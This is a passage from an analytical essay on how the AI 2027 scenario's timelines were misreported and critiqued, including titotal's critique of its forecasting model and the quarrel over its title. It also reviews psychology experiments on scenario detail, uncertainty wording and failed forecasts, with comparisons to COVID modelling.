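The paragraph didn't prevent further misunderstandings. At the end of 2025 the project released a new forecasting model, and in January 2026 several newspapers and magazines covered it. The Guardian reported that a leading expert was delaying his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". Inc. said that an expert who had predicted that AI would end humanity in 2027 was changing his mind.

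Inc.'s headline got even the story wrong. In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, and people die in 2030 in only one of the two endings. The headline put the disaster about three years too early and left out the ending in which it doesn't happen. Reporters did something similar with the figure of 4,000 deaths a day from the October 2020 chart.

The AI Futures Project published its correction soon afterwards and sorted the errors into groups. First, it said that the Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror had wrongly implied that the authors were confident of reaching some milestone in 2027. These outlets left out a probability, much as newspapers had left out the condition attached to the half-million figure. The authors are not neutral about coverage of their own work, but the headlines support this complaint.

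The second group concerned the dates. The Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post compared the old modal year with a prediction that the new model produced from median settings. The Post also compared the old modal year with Kokotajlo's new median. Neither comparison measures how far anyone's view had changed, because the two numbers would have differed even if nobody had changed their mind. On the day AI 2027 appeared, its modal year was 2027 and the median of Kokotajlo, its lead author, was 2028, so comparing the two would already have shown a one-year "delay" in AGI.

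The dates look like this when set side by side properly:

| | April 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median date for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland's median date for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 |
| Most likely period for AGI | 2027 | about 2028 or 2029 |

The last entry comes from Lifland's interview with AXRP, in which he said that the most likely year had changed much less than the medians. Compared like for like, the most likely year has moved one or two years later, Kokotajlo's median a little over two and Lifland's about three and a half. Lifland also said in the interview that newer evidence, including the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's growing revenue, might make his dates somewhat earlier again.

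The third error made the delay look even larger. The website for the new model showed Lifland's settings by default, and the same four newspapers reported the results as Kokotajlo's. Lifland has consistently expected AGI later than Kokotajlo has. Anyone who compared the scenario's 2027 with Lifland's 2035 would see an apparent delay of eight years, more than twice the change in either man's median.

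The graph had a label beside it showing whose settings were used, so the reporters could have got this right. But Kokotajlo was the famous one, so it isn't surprising that journalists assumed the front page showed his view. The project has since changed the default settings to his. The authors also accepted part of the blame for the confusion between modes and medians, conceding that they "didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently".

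Among the COVID errors, the closest match is the false claim that Ferguson had made a retraction. The match isn't exact, because the thinking behind AI 2027 really had changed, and the bad comparison exaggerated the change.

### What the authors did to invite it

The strongest evidence that the medians were hard to find is a mistake by a friendly reader, Zvi Mowshowitz. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, he wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028 because of events since publication. According to the authors' own record, Kokotajlo moved it in February 2025, before publication. Mowshowitz writes about AI forecasts constantly and was examining this one in detail, so a reporter with only an afternoon had little chance of getting the order right.

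The authors' wording also undermined their footnote. The front page opens with "We predict", although that sentence is about the size of AI's effects over the next decade, not the date. Kokotajlo was less careful in an April 2025 interview with The New York Times, where he said "we predict" about AI that would be better than people at everything, and gave the date as the end of 2027 or so. He attached no probability to this forecast, and the date was earlier than his own median.

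IHME's director made a similar mistake in 2020 when he called a conditional projection a forecast. Listeners who thought Kokotajlo was forecasting AGI in 2027 didn't misunderstand him. They would have needed to know about the footnote to learn that he meant something weaker.

A shorter second version of the story, set in 2031, would have done more than a second ending to correct the impression of overconfidence. Lifland told AXRP that the authors wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single one would make them look more confident than they were. But the two endings are the same until the committee's vote late in 2027, so they show uncertainty about what happens after superhuman AI arrives but not about when it arrives. Report 9 had a similar gap, since its many scenarios included no second baseline.

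One of the authors accepted much of this in an online discussion with a sceptic. He wrote that they probably should have either made their uncertainty clearer or taken the time to move the story to a later date once Kokotajlo's median had changed. They had expected far fewer readers, he said, and had spent most of their effort on finding more. The sceptic doubted that extra disclaimers would have worked, because he thought readers who saw graphs, footnotes and 193 pages of supporting research would conclude anyway that the authors were sure of themselves.

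### titotal and the timelines model

The most thorough critique of the research came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. It addressed the appendix that forecasts when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI company's coding much faster and more cheaply than its engineers. titotal thought the model's basic structure was bad, as well as its numbers, and said that AI 2027 described parts of its own code inaccurately.

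One of the appendix's two methods starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the longest tasks the system can complete at a given success rate. The authors began with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success in 2025 and assumed it would double in four and a half months. In one version of the model, the doubling time then stays constant, while in another each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave each version a weight of 45%.

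titotal showed that the second version has a strange property. Since each doubling takes nine tenths as long as the last, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is a finite sum:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts. A Reddit user started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which made the initial AI 60 billion times less capable by this measure. Even though such an AI could barely do anything, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, and the median moved only to 2035. The model's inputs have little effect on its forecast.

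The date depends largely on the 10%, and titotal found that AI 2027 gave little justification for that number and used it in every simulation. AI 2027 also argued that growth was accelerating because companies now release models sooner after training than they used to. If so, that is evidence against acceleration, because the older models were finished earlier than their release dates suggest and true progress has been slower than the chart of releases implies. Lifland agreed to remove the argument and later revised the model so that the 10% could vary.

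He has defended the general shape of the curve. He told AXRP that AI will eventually be better than the best people at tasks of every length, which by METR's measure means its time horizon has no upper limit. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate always stays finite, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. His newer model gives this kind of growth about 90% of the weight, with a wide spread of possible rates.

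The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but it leaves open when the acceleration begins and how strong it is, and those are what a forecaster of dates needs to know. Lifland himself named the difficulty of setting the curve's shape as one of the two biggest limitations of the method. (The other is that people disagree wildly about how long a horizon full automation of coding would require.)

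He conceded that titotal had made some good points, and said that the team had adjusted the model in response and that another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out problems before titotal did. In July 2025 he moved his own median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly, he says, because of corrections to the model. But he rejected titotal's view that this sort of forecasting has little value. Mowshowitz thanked titotal for the critique but argued in the team's defence that anyone who examined most other claims about the future of AI this closely would quickly find that they were made up.

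That defence works against rival forecasters but doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether to believe the number. How the model relates to the story matters more to that reader. Lifland told AXRP that the timelines forecast came late in the project, changed little in the plot and served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning. The date came from Kokotajlo's judgement in 2024 that AI systems were already good at most things except long tasks, and that a few more rounds of scaling up their training might fix that weakness.

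The scenario's date didn't come from the model that titotal criticised, so his criticism didn't refute the date. But readers who saw the appendix could reasonably have thought that the year 2027 came from it, because AI 2027 says on its front page that "trend extrapolations" informed the scenario.

Nguyen complained that Report 9 varied its inputs but ignored the chance that the model itself was wrong. AI 2027 had nearly the opposite fault, because it left its most important input fixed, but Lifland did allow for the model being wrong. The two versions of the model that he published gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he set his own at 2030, partly because the model might be confused or built on a poor framework. Nguyen wanted epidemiologists to make this kind of expert judgement. titotal objected that the adjusted forecast was published with almost no explanation of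 how it had been reached.

### The quarrel over the title

The dispute about the name began in the comments on Yudkowsky's (2025) post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, published on 20 December 2025, which criticised a large funder of AI safety work for having expected AGI too late. When a commenter cited AI 2027 as an example of people expecting it too early, Yudkowsky replied that he had shaken his head at the title. He thought the authors were sacrificing their credibility in 2027 for short-term gains, "on the altar of pretending to be a prophet", and that more cooperative people would suffer for it. He hadn't objected at the time because he didn't expect anyone to listen.

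Kokotajlo was surprised, because the team had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice early in the project. He was fairly confident that they would have changed the title if Yudkowsky had complained before the launch. For a while Kokotajlo had argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which would still have had a year in its planned web address, superintelligence2027.com. He had also liked "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which had held up well. Colleagues persuaded him that the title should be short and contain "27".

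Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had some influence on the project, argued that people who believe AGI may be so close should say so loudly and publicly, so that others can act with proper urgency and so that they can be corrected if it doesn't happen. Another commenter thought a different title would have drawn much less attention. A member of the AI Futures Project said that AI 2027 was "obviously not a confident prediction" and that the website had made this clear.

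The duty to speak is a good argument for publishing a short timeline, but a weaker one for the title "AI 2027", because Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They could have conveyed the urgency by saying that AGI might well arrive by 2027 and would more likely than not arrive within several years. The word "obviously" is also hard to accept after Krishnan's complaint, the January headlines and the authors' admission that they had put their medians where few people would see them.

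Yudkowsky's position also has a weakness, which the same commenter pointed out. In 2017 Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, and in December 2022 he tweeted that children conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. A writer who avoids naming a year but drops hints like these also influences people's expectations, and it is much harder to hold him to them. Kokotajlo and Lifland's title caused trouble, but they put their medians on record, which critics could then use against them.

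Boaz Barak, whose essay on how AI might go badly by 2030 came out the following summer, thought AI 2027's timelines were too aggressive but told its authors not to worry about the title. In his view, nobody will criticize them for the date if AI has advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody still expects it to remain a normal technology. If it hasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have spared them criticism. He may be right about the final verdict, but some of the damage came early, since Marcus and, by Marcus's account, Krishnan had turned against the scenario more than a year before 2027 began.

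Lifland's own assessment was mixed. In the interview published in August 2026, he said the name had made people focus on the date more than the team expected. He was glad that many readers had come to think AGI could arrive quickly, which was the message the authors had intended. But some had fixed on 2027 exactly, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median. He was also disappointed that so few people had responded with good alternative scenarios, even though the authors had offered prizes for them.

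## What do experiments show about readers of scenarios and missed warnings?

The quarrel over AI 2027's title rested on the beliefs that a detailed story makes readers expect its outcome more than they should, and that an author who turns out wrong in public loses credibility. Psychologists have tested both, mostly with floods, elections, volcanoes and share prices. They have good evidence that detail raises people's estimates of how likely an outcome is. How much credibility an author loses by being wrong depends partly on how the claim was worded, and stating a number doesn't always reduce the loss.

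### Does detail make an outcome seem likelier?

People often judge a detailed prediction more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In their best-known problem, they described Linda as a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Most people thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller. When she was described only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone avoided the mistake. The detail about feminism misled people because it fitted what they had read about her.

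Other experiments in the same paper used scenarios of future events. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of events in the following year. Half of them judged a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half judged an earthquake in California that would cause a flood and drown more than 1,000 people. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers distort less than they distort an ordinary average.)

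Professional forecasters made a larger error. The 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982 were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group gave an average chance of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average chance of 0.47%, more than three times as high, to the same suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The gap was smaller for a similar pair of questions about oil. The forecasters gave a 0.22% chance to a 30% drop in American oil consumption, and a 0.36% chance to the same drop together with a dramatic rise in prices.

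Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. If Russia did invade Poland, a break in relations would be fairly likely, and that higher conditional probability then raises their estimate for the whole story. Newspapers made a related mistake when they dropped the condition from COVID projections. In both cases, people give too little weight to whether the first event will occur.

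Readers overestimate the probability of a scenario in large part because one event in it seems to cause another. When 115 students chose between two statements about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. Among 90 others, for whom the man over 55 was a second, unrelated person, only 29% rated the combination as more probable. A motive has a similar effect. Some students read that a smuggler under investigation might have "killed one of his employees", while others read that he might have killed one to keep him from talking to the police. Only 23% of the first group ranked the killing as likelier than drug addiction, against 50% of the second. In Tversky and Kahneman's experience, a motive raises estimates when it is reasonable and fairly likely but wouldn't have occurred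 to the reader unprompted, and a good scenario writer looks for causes of this kind.

People made the same error about bets in which nobody mentioned probability, so reading "probable" as something like "plausible as a story" may explain some answers but not all. In one version, 59 people imagined rolling a die with four green faces and two red ones, and chose a sequence to bet on. They could pick red-green-red-red-red, or the same five rolls followed by a green. Of the 59, 63% chose the longer sequence, although anyone who won with it would also have won with the shorter one.

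A more serious limit is that both groups of forecasters thought a diplomatic break very unlikely. The experiment shows that a story can roughly triple a very small estimate, but not that it can turn a sceptic into a believer. Each forecaster also saw only one version, so no individual contradicted himself. People often did contradict themselves when they compared both statements directly, as in the Linda and heart-attack problems.

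Explaining the error helps only sometimes. When Tversky and Kahneman gave 88 Stanford students two arguments about the dice, 76% picked the correct one, but a similar argument did much less to correct people about Linda. Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the forecasters' study in his blog post *Burdensome Details*. He worried about futurists "spinning unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories" and compared correcting oneself on a single problem to putting on a sticking plaster. His own later story about Sable also risks seeming more plausible because of its detail.

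Tversky and Kahneman noticed that people also favour an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways. In their example, the success of a careful plan is easy to picture, while its failure could have any number of causes. In a dated AI scenario, the chain of likely steps leads to AGI arriving on schedule, and readers can easily overlook the individually unlikely delays that Max Harms found missing from AI 2027. Tversky and Kahneman still saw legitimate uses for scenarios, such as stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

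Imagining an event may be enough to make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, studied 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups didn't differ in their predictions of the team's results. In both experiments, asking some students to explain the imagined event as well made no further difference. If the same holds for AI scenarios, a reader who never opens AI 2027's appendices could be affected as much as one who studies them.

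Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter extended the finding in 1982 to events in people's own lives. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. The researchers also asked homeowners to imagine watching and enjoying cable television, and they were later more likely to subscribe. Subscriptions are better evidence than questionnaire ratings because people spent their own money. But it's hard to tell whether imagining cable made a subscription seem more probable or just made cable more attractive. Later work suggests that repetition strengthens the effect, which could matter for a scenario that people discuss for months.

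### Does a label or a range change how people read a number?

Authors can try to correct for all this with a cautious label or a range, and the best evidence on both comes from experiments on official statistics. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. Adding a single cautious word mostly didn't make readers notice uncertainty. The experiments didn't compare the labels "scenario", "projection" and "forecast".

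In one experiment, people who read that unemployment had fallen "by an estimated 116,000" considered the figure no more uncertain than did people who read only the number. The word "around" likewise didn't make a figure in a story about migration seem less certain. On the BBC site, readers of a live article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Only those who saw the range thought the number clearly less certain than those who saw the number alone did. If "estimated" has so little effect right beside a number, it seems optimistic to rely on the word "scenario" at the top of a web page, although that is an inference from one kind of label to another.

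Stating the range lowered trust little, if at all. In the first online experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Their average trust in the number was 4.52 when they read nothing about uncertainty and 4.31 when they saw a minimum and maximum, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Average trust fell to 3.51 when they read only that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Trust in the writers of the report also fell a little with this vague wording, but not with the range.

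Across the four online experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and stating the uncertainty in words lowered it by 0.55. (A standard deviation measures how much individual answers typically vary, so 0.15 is a small shift and 0.55 a moderate one.) The format of the range mattered somewhat. In the third experiment, a central estimate followed by its range did not measurably lower trust, but a range alone did, as did a number followed by "±99,000". The width of the range made little difference, but the researchers only halved and doubled it, and AI timelines may need ranges that cover decades.

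Research on the pandemic supports the main finding. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested COVID statistics on 10,519 people. Giving a numerical range reduced trust in the number slightly or not at all, and didn't affect trust in its source.

Researchers disagree about whether readers' existing beliefs change how they react to uncertainty. In the migration experiment, people with negative and positive views of immigration reacted to the uncertainty in the same way. But Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, argue that the reaction depends on whether the evidence agrees with what readers already think. They expected an admission of uncertainty to reduce trust most among people who already agreed with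 the evidence. If so, hedges in AI scenarios would reduce trust most among readers who already worry about AI.

Admitting that the evidence is weak seems to reduce trust more than giving a range does. In *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, researchers at Cambridge report that people trusted and used information less when they read that its quality was low or uncertain. Adding a reason didn't help, and people who were told the evidence was high quality trusted and used it no more than people who were told nothing about its quality. A modeller who cares mainly about being trusted therefore has a reason to publish ranges from the model and leave out the sort of weakness that Nguyen wanted Ferguson's team to discuss.

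In all these experiments on ranges and quality, readers had no chance to see the statements proved wrong. For example, they never learned the true number of tigers. Forecasters have a harder time, because their readers eventually learn what happened.

### What did alarming COVID messages do to trust?

Kreps and Kriner studied a problem closer to that of Report 9 in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020). In May and June 2020, they ran five survey experiments on more than 6,000 American adults, who read different statements about COVID models and then answered questions about models and science. According to the Cornell University press release *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), messages that stressed the most frightening projections raised support for using models in policy by 21%, mostly among people who knew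 less about science. The release cites as an example of such language an Atlantic article that called Georgia's reopening an "experiment in human sacrifice".

The effect of criticism depended on who made it. Support for using models to guide reopening fell by 13% after people read a quotation in which Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, disparaged virus models. Support for science in general also fell. Criticism from Republicans had no such effect, probably because people expected it from them. Similarly, criticism of an AI risk scenario might do more harm if it comes from someone who shares the author's worries than from a known sceptic such as Gary Marcus, though the comparison between American parties and two camps in a technical argument is loose.

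Reports of these experiments differ on whether acknowledging uncertainty reduced trust in science. Kreps says in the press release that politicians and journalists can acknowledge uncertainty without undermining confidence in science. But Medical News Today's *Difficulties in communicating COVID-19 science made clear in new study* reports that people trusted the science less when politicians made its uncertainty clear. Both may be true for different wordings, since the researchers distinguished between acknowledging uncertainty, putting it in context, and using it to attack the models.

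Both researchers advise against exaggeration, because people may turn against science when a frightening projection fails. That advice is sensible, but the 21% gain doesn't support it, because the gain comes from people's immediate reactions and the researchers are predicting a later backlash. Kriner warned, in PsyPost's *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models but not Republican criticism erodes public trust* (2020), that a few more months of the pandemic and of party conflict could have changed the results.

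### What happens when the forecast fails?

In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested how people's view of an expert changes when something the expert called unlikely happens. In their first experiment, 291 people read about an erupting volcano near a capital city. A volcanologist told some of them that the lava was "unlikely" to reach 3.5 kilometres, and told others that there was a "20% likelihood" that it would. The rest saw both the word and the number, in either order. Everyone rated how much they trusted the volcanologist and how knowledgeable he seemed, then learned that the lava had gone further than 3.5 kilometres and rated him again.

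The expert lost credibility whatever he had said, but he lost least when he had given only the number and most when he had given only the word. He lost significantly more when he had put "(20% likelihood)" after "unlikely" than when he had given the number alone. Jenkins and colleagues think that "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening. When people in related experiments had to complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km", they tended to choose distances greater than any shown in a chart of possible outcomes. In effect, they treated "unlikely" as a probability of zero. In two further experiments, the expert lost about as much credibility after giving a numerical range as after giving a single number.

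Ferguson made this kind of statement when he said that British deaths were "unlikely to exceed 20,000". The experiments suggest that he would have lost less credibility by saying "a 20% chance of more than 20,000", if that was what he meant, but not that he would have escaped criticism.

People who write AI scenarios usually face the opposite failure, where they warn of something that doesn't happen. Collins and Mandel (2019) tested both kinds of failure in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*. They asked 258 people to imagine a financial adviser who said that a company's shares were "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or had "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance" of doing so. The participants then learned that they had followed the advice, and whether it had made them richer or poorer.

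| What the adviser said | Shares rose | Shares fell |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" or 20% | The number kept more credibility | The word earned more credibility |
| "Likely" or 70% | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The top left cell repeats the volcano result with a new story and new participants, which makes it more believable. The bottom right cell is bad news for anyone who confidently predicts AGI by a certain year, because neither words nor numbers protected the forecaster better when a likely event failed to occur. *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, an earlier paper by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, included the same kind of failure, and again the format made no significant difference.

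The top right cell is the most relevant to an honest author of a short timeline. Suppose such an author gives AGI a 20% chance by the end of 2027, as Kokotajlo reportedly did in early 2026, and it doesn't arrive. The author was right to think it improbable. Yet in the share experiment, an adviser in this position was less credible after saying "about a 20% chance" than after saying "unlikely". Collins and Mandel attribute this to people hearing forecasts as advice. "Unlikely to rise" sounds like a recommendation not to buy, which turned out well, while "a 20% chance" can sound like a mild recommendation to buy. A 20% chance of AGI similarly sounds like a reason to prepare, and if AGI doesn't arrive, readers may feel that the author gave bad advice. Collins and Mandel propose separating the two, with numbers for the forecast and a reasoned argument for the advice.

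Neither words nor numbers can make up for a forecast that doesn't match events. Across all conditions, advisers had an average credibility of 6.97 when their forecasts matched events and 3.92 when they didn't, a gap far larger than the average difference between using words and using numbers. Each comparison between a word and a number for the low probability included only about 65 or 70 people, although a second experiment supported the same explanation.

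### Changed minds and false alarms

Authors can also lose trust by changing their position before anyone knows the outcome. In April 2020, Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey showed 1,900 Americans the latest official projection of COVID deaths. A randomly chosen group also read how President Trump had earlier played down the threat. That group revised their own estimates less in response to the projection and reported less trust in the government. Trump's earlier statements were reassuring, so the experiment didn't test how people respond after a false alarm. But it suggests that people discount a new number when they remember that its source used to say something different, and readers may react the same way to Kokotajlo's revised dates.

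A short warning may prevent some of this harm. In an experiment with 1,399 people, emphasising that health authorities had changed their guidance lowered participants' opinion of the authorities and their intention to protect themselves. The effect disappeared when participants first read a brief notice that guidance might change. Such a notice would have been easy to try in AI 2027 in April 2025.

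People's memories of forecasts also shift. Before President Nixon's trips to Peking and Moscow in 1972, researchers asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes, and afterwards asked them without warning to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had occurred and, to a lesser extent, lower probabilities to events they believed hadn't. A reader who took AI 2027 quite seriously in 2025 may therefore sincerely believe in 2028 that they had always doubted it.

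Only one of the studies discussed here concerns warnings of a real and immediate danger. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. The natural explanation is that residents who had sheltered for nothing were slower to shelter again. The study compares places instead of assigning false alarms at random, so some unmeasured difference between those places could explain part of the result. But it measures deaths and injuries, which are much better evidence of harm than a lower score on a trust scale.

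### How far do the results apply to AI scenarios?

None of these studies used an AI scenario with specific dates. Most participants read a few sentences once, often about an invented situation, and answered questions straight away. The cable and BBC experiments reached people in ordinary life, but neither involved a warning. Readers of AI 2027 may spend hours on the story, argue about it online and then watch the news for years. Over that time, the effect of the story or the damage from a missed prediction could grow or fade.

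Given the studies of detail, authors still bear some responsibility for how people read their scenarios. If a causal story can mislead professional forecasters, a scenario writer should expect readers to think the scenario more likely than the writer does, and a footnote is a weak defence. Critics can't infer from this that any particular reader was misled, or that the scenario's outcome is improbable.

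The evidence is thinner for Yudkowsky's fear that a missed 2027 date would harm other people who warn about AI. Cuomo's criticism of virus models lowered support for science in general, so doubts about one claim can spread. But stating uncertainty about an official figure did not change overall trust in government statistics, and neither case involved a failed forecast. The tornado study gives the best reason to take false alarms seriously, but it covers places with a long record of warnings, so it doesn't show how much harm a single missed date would do.

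## If a predicted disaster does not happen, was it prevented or never coming?

Simmons and Sutter could count a tornado warning as a false alarm whenever no tornado came, because taking shelter does nothing to stop a tornado. Warnings about epidemics are harder to score because people who believe them may act and prevent the epidemic. An author whose predicted disaster does not happen can therefore say that the warning worked. That is sometimes true, but an author who was simply wrong can say it too.

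### Two prevention paradoxes

In April 2020 Christian Drosten, Germany's leading COVID expert, complained to The Guardian that people had turned against him because the country's response had succeeded. According to CodeBlue's *German Coronavirus Expert Moots Targeted Testing* (2020), he said Germany's intensive-care units were half empty because of early, widespread testing and because each case was infecting fewer than one other person on average. "People are claiming we overreacted," he said, and he called the reaction the "prevention paradox". About 1,000 people had attended the latest of Berlin's weekly rallies against the lockdown. Drosten thought Germans were judging the danger by their own quiet hospitals and ignoring New York and Spain.

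This confusion is hard to avoid when a disease is severe. *Mechanics of pandemics* explains that if many infected people need intensive care, hospitals fill up while infections are still rare. Governments that want to protect hospitals must keep infections even rarer, so most people don't know anyone who is ill, though they do know that the shops are shut.

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had earlier used the phrase for a measure that does a population a lot of good but does little for each person who takes part, as *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* recounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a daily pill cuts the yearly risk of a heart attack from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. If a million people take it for a year, they have 1,000 fewer heart attacks, but 999 out of every 1,000 people gain nothing. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability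 in substance use prevention* adds that public support for such measures may be weak as a result.

Drosten was describing a mistake about the past, in which people see little harm and infer that there was little danger. Rose's paradox doesn't require anyone to be mistaken. Writers conflated the two during the pandemic. *COVID-19 – An Opportunity to Redesign Health Policy Thinking*, for example, called the hidden benefits of COVID measures a modern case of Rose's paradox. The two overlap a little, since a healthy twenty-year-old who stayed at home in 2020 gained little personally. But only Drosten's version can help a forecaster explain a failed prediction, and it is the one meant from here on.

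### Why the defence can be true and still excuse anything

People's response to a weather forecast has no measurable effect on the weather. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* contrasts this with epidemics, where the human response is part of what the forecaster is trying to predict. If a model projects a shortage of critical-care beds and this prompts measures that prevent the shortage, the model will appear to have overestimated the need. *Performative paternalism* uses this example to show that a model's predictive accuracy is an incomplete guide to its worth.

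A little arithmetic shows how far the defence can go. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a danger is real or imaginary. If it is real, there is a 90% chance of disaster when nobody acts and a 10% chance when people do. If it is imaginary, there is no disaster either way. Now suppose the disaster doesn't happen. If nobody acted, the probability that the danger was real falls from 50% to about 9%. If people did act, it falls only to 47%:

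(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47

So after an effective response, the absence of a disaster is almost no evidence for or against the danger having been real. Neither critics nor the author can use it to show whether the warning was right, so both need other evidence.

Experts are good at finding such explanations after the event. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from specialists in world politics and went back to them once the outcomes were known. Some who had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian pointed out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded. Some who had expected white minority rule in South Africa to last said it would have lasted without two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. The more confident experts had been, the more they tended to use such defences, and those who used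 them most tended not to lower their confidence after a wrong forecast.

Jason Collins writes in his review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts often said they had nearly been right, but almost none made the same excuse for others who had missed. Some said they had made "the right mistake", because it is better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted his scoring in favour of the experts who said this, mostly "hedgehogs", his name for people who explain the world through one big idea, but they still did worse than the others. Forecasters who had started out confident ended up sounding like sceptics about forecasting itself.

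Tetlock added that any of these defences may be correct. The 1991 coup, for example, might have succeeded. The claim that a warning worked may also be correct, but like the other defences it depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observed.

"The warning worked" is easy to confuse with "better safe than sorry", but it claims that without the warning the disaster would have happened, or very probably would have. An author who says it was better to be safe can admit that the disaster was always unlikely, and argue that it would have been bad enough to justify the precautions. That can be an excellent argument, but it requires estimates of how likely the disaster was and how much harm it would have done. An author who switches from the first reply to the second when questioned has given up the original warning without saying so.

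### Five tests

The following questions can separate a fair use of the defence from an excuse.

1. Did the author name the preventive action beforehand? If the author did, the scenario contained its own exception. If not, almost anything that happened in the meantime can be called prevention.
2. Did anyone take that action? Announcing a measure is not enough, and neither is taking a much weaker one.
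3. Did the action come before events departed from the scenario? A cause can't come after its effect.
4. Was the action large enough to explain the gap between the scenario and what happened? It may explain part of the gap.
5. Is there a comparison case without the action? This could be another country, a company that carried on or a machine that nobody repaired.

The claim that action prevented a predicted disaster fails for any departure from the prediction that happened before the action. If there is no comparison case, the claim is unproven but may still be true. Comparison cases are rare, and Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, called them "the elusive control groups in policy debates".

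Passing all five would show that the action prevented the disaster. The author may still deserve no credit, because people could have acted for reasons unrelated to the scenario.

### Report 9's half-million deaths

Ferguson's team named the preventive measures in the same report that gave the figure of 510,000 deaths, and the British government took many of those measures within a week.

Infections may well have peaked before the lockdown gained legal force on 26 March 2020, three days after Boris Johnson announced it and ten days after official advice to keep a distance. It is therefore safer to credit official advice, public caution and the lockdown together for keeping Britain below the no-action figure than to credit the lockdown alone.

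Whether the measures were large enough to explain the gap depends on how many people would have died without them. On the assumptions of the February 2020 briefing, with 80% of 66 million people infected and an infection fatality rate (the share of infected people who die) of 1%, the result is 528,000, close to Report 9's total. (That total also left out any extra deaths caused by overwhelmed hospitals.)

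The evidence for the fatality rate was thin in March 2020. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* points out that Report 9 took its assumptions from a preprint that Ferguson had co-written and that had not yet been peer reviewed. The preprint's data included 2,946 deaths in China, six flights from China and a cruise ship.

Later that year Ioannidis (2020), in *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data*, calculated a much lower number. He used antibody surveys to estimate how many people had been infected in each place, then divided deaths there by that estimate. Across 51 locations the median rate was 0.27%, or 0.23% after he corrected for the type of antibody test. Ari Joffe (2021), in *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, cited the 0.23% among his reasons for turning against lockdowns. He added that an epidemic would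 probably start to shrink once 20–40% of people were immune.

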